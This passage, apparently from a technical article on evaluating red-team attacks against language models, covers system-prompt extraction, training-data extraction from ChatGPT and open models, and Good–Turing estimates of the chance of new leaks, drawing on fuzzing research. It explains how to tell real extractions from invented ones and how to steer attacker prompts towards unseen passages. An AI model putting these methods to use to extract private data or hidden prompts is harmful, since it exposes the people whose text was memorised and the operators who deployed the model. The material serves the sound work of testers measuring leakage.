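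*Retracing the Past* likewise linked memorised output to moments of high uncertainty. Together, these results suggest that a search should look for unusual ways to start a response, then judge the text that follows by its likelihood. A single rarity score for the whole response would mix the rarity of the start with the likelihood of the rest.

### One system prompt: agreement is evidence

A tester trying to extract a system prompt is looking for one text, so every successful extraction should return roughly the same thing. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) uses this similarity to tell real extractions from text the model made up when the true prompt is unknown.

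They sent up to 105 different queries for each hidden prompt. A small language model, trained on 16,000 earlier extractions, then estimated how much of the prompt each response contained, given the other responses. The method took the response with the highest estimate as its guess and accepted it if the estimate was at least 90%. More than 90% of the accepted guesses were correct on every model in this comparison except Alpaca-7B, where 80% were. A guess counted as correct if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order, so a correct guess could still lack a password.

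A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why agreement helps. Suppose one attempt in three returns the true prompt, and two inventions match each other once in 50 times. If the attempts are independent, two attempts will both return the true prompt 11.1% of the time and return matching inventions 0.9% of the time. A matching pair is therefore genuine about 93% of the time, compared with 33% for a single extraction. If two inventions matched half the time, as they might when the tester repeats one prompt, a matching pair would also be genuine only 33% of the time, so agreement would add nothing.

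In *Just Ask* (January 2026), extracted texts were more similar when one technique was repeated than when different techniques were compared. The similarity scores were 0.915 and 0.782 for Microsoft's Phi-4, and 0.92 and 0.809 for Qwen3-235B. The paper counts its extraction as successful on all 41 models it lists, but only 32 have a score for agreement between techniques, so the evidence is thinner for the other nine.

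Agreement among a model's responses doesn't prove that there was a secret to find. An open-weight model has a system prompt only if whoever runs it supplies one. Without one, the model might still describe its trained habits similarly each time, and the tester could mistake the description for hidden instructions. Planting a known secret, as Serpa and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

Rarity weighting works against evidence that comes from agreement between responses. Suppose that 12 of 20 responses agree and the other eight are all different. Dividing energy by frequency would give each of those eight 12 times as much energy as the repeated response, which is probably the right one. A tester trying to extract a system prompt is better off looking for the response that recurs.

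For training data, requiring outputs to agree would discard most of the leaks. Over 93% of the memorised strings that Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT appeared only once. They could confirm those strings because they compared them with nine terabytes of web text rather than with each other.

### Many passages: what the hit rate hides

Nie and colleagues print five of the prompts that LeakAgent wrote to extract training data, and all five mention AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing service. Five prompts are too few to show that the attacker had collapsed, and they don't show which passages it recovered. But LeakAgent's second training stage would push it towards collapse, because that stage rewards recovering one selected passage. Its roughly 1,180 hits, a 5.9% hit rate, could have recovered hundreds of different passages or a few pages about AWS.

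The first stage alone had a hit rate of 0.2%, or about 40 hits. A tester would need the number of distinct leaks from each stage to tell whether the second stage exposed more private text.

Nasr and colleagues give both kinds of figure for open models. These three each generated a billion tokens:

| Model | Output tokens that were memorised | Different memorised strings of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
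| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia 1.4B, trained with duplicates removed | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| GPT-Neo 6B | 0.220% | 591,475 |

The second Pythia model emitted memorised text 28% more often than the first but yielded only 3% more different strings. The count of different strings can also mislead if the test is short. GPT-Neo 6B looks the safest of the three here, but in longer runs it yielded more different strings than the first Pythia model, which had begun to repeat itself. Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 30 million different strings from GPT-Neo with 500 times as much output.

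Counting strings of a fixed length also exaggerates the number of separate leaks, because a single memorised passage of 200 tokens contains 151 overlapping strings of 50 tokens. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) shows that long texts are still a concern with newer commercial models. One book could add thousands of strings to a tester's count, so a privacy report should give the number of separate sources as well.

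#### How uneven is the leakage?

Some texts leak far more easily than others. Several hundred of the 200,000 ordinary samples from GPT-2 were copies of the same text, the user guidelines of a streaming site. Nasr and colleagues also found that passages with many copies in the training data were easier to extract. An attacker that repeats whatever works will therefore tend to recover widespread text, although a passage that appears only once may be more private.

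ChatGPT's output looked much less repetitive. About 4% of the extracted strings appeared twice, and only 0.05% appeared ten times or more. Some passages may still have been much easier to extract than others. Nasr and colleagues had recovered a little over 10,000 examples from what was probably a vast pool, and a sample that small would contain few repeats either way.

The prompt also affects how much memorised text a model leaks. Small changes to the attack on ChatGPT changed the amount by a factor of more than 100. GPT-Neo 6B could complete 5,010 passages in one test set when given their openings. General prompts recovered 1,799 of these, plus 618 others that the model had not completed from their openings. Different prompts recover different parts of what a model has memorised, so a count from one attacker is a lower limit on what the model can leak.

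The oracle can lower the count further by missing matches. When researchers checked 494 of ChatGPT's outputs by hand with a search engine, they found 150 on the web, while the nine-terabyte collection had matched only 70.

### Estimating the chance of a new leak

A tester can estimate what an attacker still has to find from a simple record of which passages it has recovered and how often. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

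chance that the next hit is new ≈ (passages seen exactly once) / (all hits so far)

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces the Good-Turing estimate through Turing's work on the Enigma cipher machine. To see why the estimate works, we can remove one hit from the record at random and check whether its passage appears anywhere else. If it doesn't, that hit would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The share of such hits is the number of passages seen once divided by the total number of hits.

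The mathematics is short. Suppose that each hit has probability p of returning a particular passage. The chance of seeing that passage exactly once in n hits is n · p · (1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all passages gives the expected number seen once, and dividing by n leaves

Σ p · (1 − p)^(n−1)

This is also the chance that hit n is a new passage, since the first n − 1 hits must miss that passage and hit n must find it. The formula holds for any number of passages, however evenly they leak.

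LeakAgent's two hit totals make a useful example, but the numbers of passages seen once are invented here:

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Hits | 1,180 | 40 |
| Passages seen exactly once (invented) | 12 | 31 |
| Chance that the next hit is new | 1% | 78% |
| New passages expected in the next 1,000 queries | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The last row multiplies the chance that a hit is new by the hit rate, which equals the number of passages seen once divided by the number of queries. Attacker A has almost 30 times as many hits, but B would find new passages more than twice as fast, so a tester who wanted new leaks would do better to spend the next 1,000 queries on B. However, B's 78% is based on only 40 hits and could easily be off by ten percentage points.

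The estimated chance of a new hit is the number of strings that appeared once divided by the number of all hits, including repeats. The 93% figure for ChatGPT is the share of distinct strings that appeared once, so the chance of a new hit would be somewhat lower. If 4% of the strings appeared twice and the remaining 3% appeared four times each, there would be 113 hits for every 100 distinct strings, and the estimate would be 93/113, or 82%.

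#### Estimating the total

Predicting the next hit is much easier than estimating how much a model has memorised in total. To estimate the total, Nasr and colleagues first considered mark and recapture, which ecologists use to count fish in a lake. The ecologists catch and mark N fish, later catch K fish, and find that L of those have marks. If every fish is equally easy to catch, the lake holds about NK/L fish.

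Some memorised passages are easier to catch than others. Suppose half of all hits come from 100 easy passages and the other half from 10,000 hard ones. Two samples of 1,000 hits would each contain about 587 different passages, with about 122 in common, mostly easy ones. Mark and recapture would then estimate a total of about 2,800 passages, when the true total is 10,100. Good–Turing would still correctly estimate, from the first sample, that the next hit has about a 48% chance of being new.

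To look further ahead, Nasr and colleagues applied Good–Turing repeatedly. They used its probabilities to simulate the next hit, added that hit to the record, and recalculated before simulating another. This gave better lower bounds than the alternatives they tried, but the estimates were too low when there was little data. On GPT-Neo 6B, the method needed about 500 million extracted examples to reach a good estimate.

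Nasr and colleagues had far fewer examples for ChatGPT, and Good–Turing gave a total of at least 1.5 million different strings. They advise against relying on this figure. By comparing ChatGPT's rate of new strings with GPT-Neo's, they guessed that the true total was probably in the hundreds of millions. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 100, so a tester with a few thousand hits should use Good–Turing to decide whether to continue, not to estimate how much a model has memorised.

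### Why the attacker has to be frozen

Good–Turing assumes that every hit comes from the same distribution, which is true while the attacker's weights and settings stay fixed but not while it trains. Fuzzing researchers had the same problem when deciding when to stop testing.

Böhme, who also led the work on AFLFast, applied Good–Turing to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018) to put an upper limit on residual risk, the chance that the next input reveals a bug when the fuzzer has found none. The fuzzer estimates the chance that the next input exercises a new path by dividing the number of paths exercised by exactly one input by the total number of inputs. In one example, the estimate was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. Since most new paths contain no bug, the chance of finding a bug should be lower.

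Greybox fuzzers break the assumption behind this limit. Each time AFL finds new coverage, it adds a seed, and mutating that seed makes some unexplored paths easier to reach. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing greatly underestimate the risk, because the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the search. They call this error adaptive bias. A tester who stopped when the estimate looked safe might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer.

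With an RL attacker, the Good–Turing estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose an attacker recovers 30 different passages once each early in training, then collapses and recovers one other passage 1,000 times. Good–Turing puts the chance of finding a new passage at 30/1,030, or about 3%, but the collapsed attacker has almost no chance of finding one. If training has just taught the attacker a new kind of prompt, the estimate could be much too low because it is based on earlier results. LeakAgent's 5.9% includes queries from its training, so even a full list of its hits wouldn't meet the conditions for the estimate.

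The simplest remedy is to stop training the attacker, keep its sampling settings fixed, and collect a fresh set of hits from an unchanged target. Collecting 1,000 hits takes about 17,000 queries at a hit rate of 5.9%, but at 0.2% it takes 500,000, which may be far more than the tester can run. Someone testing a prompt fuzzer would also have to stop adding seeds and keep the selection probabilities fixed.

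Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, try to reduce the bias without stopping the search. They take short stretches of the record, in which the fuzzer has changed little, and shuffle each stretch to remove any trend over time. They then make estimates from many stretches and extend the trend in those estimates to predict later values. On four of five programs, the predictions had at most a tenth of the error of a standard method that ignores the bias. An RL tester could borrow the idea by using only hits from the latest updates, but one update can change a policy more than one new seed changes a fuzzer.

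Even specialised methods make large errors. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested three estimators on greybox fuzzing with eight programs. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, one was about 2,600 times too low and another about 70 times too high. The paper's own estimator was the best of the three, but was still about 33 times too high. If a tester can draw a fresh sample from a frozen attacker, that is clearly the safer option.

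#### Several passages in one response

Lee and Böhme also deal with a problem that fixed-length strings cause in privacy tests. In their example, the hundredth input to a program takes a long, unexplored route and raises the number of items seen once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by the 100 inputs gives 10.21, which can't be a probability, so they instead count the inputs that contain at least one such item. There are three, so the estimate is 3%.

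Counting overlapping strings separately can also inflate the estimated chance of a new leak. If 1,180 responses contain memorised text and only one of them has a passage that appears nowhere else, the estimate is 1/1,180, or about 0.08%. But a 200-token passage contains 151 overlapping strings, and counting each one would raise the estimate to 151/1,180, or 13%. A tester should therefore count responses that contain something seen only once, not the strings.

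#### Choosing prompts by what they still turn up

One of the estimators that Lee and Böhme tested divides the number of items seen once while mutating a seed by the number of times the fuzzer has selected that seed. A tester could use a similar figure to set each seed's energy in a prompt fuzzer.

Suppose two prompts have each had 100 mutants. Forty of the first prompt's mutants recovered the same passage. Only six of the second prompt's mutants recovered a passage, but five of those recovered passages that no other response contains. GPTFuzzer's rule would favour the first prompt because it succeeds more often, whereas counting passages seen once would favour the second.

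Scoring a prompt by what its mutants recover would also avoid a weakness of AFLFast's schedule. If a prompt once recovered a rare passage but its next 100 mutants recovered nothing, its f(i) would still be 1, and AFLFast would keep increasing its energy. The mutant-based score would fall as the failures added up. This score suits a prompt fuzzer better than an RL attacker, because an RL attacker's old results become less useful as its policy changes.
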